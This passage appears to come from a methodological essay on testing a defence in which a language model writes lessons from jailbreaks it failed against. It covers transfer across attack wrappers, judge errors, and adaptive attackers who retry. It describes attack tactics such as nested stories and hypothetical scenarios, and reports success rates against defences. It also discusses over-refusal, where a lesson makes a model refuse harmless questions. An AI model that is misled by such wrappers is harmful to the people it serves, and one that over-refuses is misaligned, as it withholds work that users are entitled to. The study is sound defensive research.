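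These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but ten phrasings of one request are not. In one of Miller's examples from real data, accounting for related questions tripled the standard error. The example above has a more serious limitation of the same kind, because all 200 hypothetical scenarios use one new wrapper and the model wrote only one lesson. More prompts would make the estimate for that wrapper and lesson more precise but wouldn't show whether other lessons transfer to other wrappers. Twenty prompts in each of ten wrappers would provide better evidence of transfer than 200 in one, and the researchers should also repeat the test with lessons from several attacks.

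Even a reliable 8-point effect wouldn't show that the lesson captured the tactic. If a general reminder lowered success on the same scenarios to 43 percent, the lesson's content would account for at most about 1 point of the drop. The researchers should also test harmless hypothetical scenarios. If the model's refusal rate rises by 8 points on those too, it has become warier of hypothetical questions without getting better at telling which are harmful.

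### Familiar attacks, unreliable judges and disputed structures

The original attack may be in the model's training data, in which case its lesson could repeat a published description instead of drawing on its own failure. Comparing results with and without the lesson doesn't rule this out, since the training may have no effect on the model's response to the attack until the lesson is in the prompt. Researchers could invent new wrappers for the test, or split attacks by publication date, as Dabas and colleagues did, and use only those newer than the model's training data. They could also ask the model for a lesson about nested-story attacks before showing it one. If that lesson works equally well, the model learned little from the failure.

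Judge errors can distort the comparison because a lesson can change the kind of answer being judged. A model with a lesson might write the story but keep the instructions vague, and a judge might make more mistakes on such answers than on full compliance or a plain refusal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two systems that both give harmful answers half of the time. The judge labels 80 percent of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. This false 14-point difference is larger than the 8-point effect in the worked example.

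Judges disagree enough to change a study's results. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30 percent on two of the models. Choi and colleagues had a second judge rescore all their stored answers. This changed no system's results by more than 0.3 points on AgentHarm, but it raised the undefended model's attack success rate on HarmBench by 10.4 points. The defended results on HarmBench didn't depend on a judge, so changing the judge would have changed the apparent benefit of the defence. Human reviewers should check a sample of answers from every group and condition, without knowing which ones came from a model with a lesson.

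The test requests can be faulty too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published set of supposedly harmful requests and finds that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of its ten political requests. A lesson that made the model refuse all ten would look like an improvement, even though much of the change would be over-refusal.

Researchers may also disagree about which attacks share a structure. Choi and colleagues sort attacks into eight families and a category for everything else. They class role-play as "role injection" and a fictional research project as "persuasion", so they might well put the nested story and the hypothetical scenario in different families, though both present instructions as something else. In that case, they would count success on the scenario as transfer between families, while here it counts as transfer within one tactic.

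Experiments could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could change one feature of an attack at a time and see which changes make it fail, since changing a surface feature shouldn't stop it from working. If both attacks fail once the instructions no longer pass for fiction or speculation, that is evidence that they share a tactic. Researchers should do this before they test the lesson. If they decided afterwards that two attacks share a structure because the lesson stopped both, the test would be circular. Where experts still disagree about how to group the attacks, researchers should report the results under each grouping.

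### Attackers who try again

The tests so far use a fixed set of prompts, but real attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that building a robust defence can look easier than it is when the test attackers are fixed or have few resources. Bayoumi and colleagues measured the difference by giving an automated attacker up to ten attempts per request. Attack success was 8 to 40 percentage points higher than on a fixed benchmark across two models, each tested with three defences and with none. The strongest defence let through 9.7 percent of the fixed attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 45.0 percent of the adaptive ones.

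The fixed benchmark also hid a difference between two defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The safety reminder let through 8.0 percent of the fixed attacks, and a defence that marks the user's message as data let through 7.0 percent. Against the adaptive attacker, the rates were 16.3 and 31.3 percent respectively. Two lessons with the same score on fixed prompts could likewise perform very differently once attackers adapt.

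Most of the attacker's advantage on Qwen came from having more attempts. In a sample of 100 requests against the strongest defence, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the model's replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. In the worked example, a 5 percent success rate per attempt would rise to about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) after ten independent attempts. For hypothetical scenarios, the rates would be above 99 percent with or without the lesson. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others. The undefended Qwen's rate rose from 34 percent on the fixed prompts to 74 percent with ten attempts, whereas independent attempts would have given 98 percent. Still, a defence's small advantage on single attempts may matter little against an attacker who keeps trying.

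An adaptive test should give the attacker the same number of attempts against the lesson as against each comparison text. Researchers should record how many attempts each success took and what the attacker changed to get it. A new wrapper should be enough to get past a lesson tied to nested stories, while a lesson about the tactic should force the attacker to find a different tactic, which would probably take more attempts. If the memory keeps updating during the test, each success gives the model another attack to learn from. Researchers should therefore test the original lesson with the memory frozen before they let the model write new lessons.
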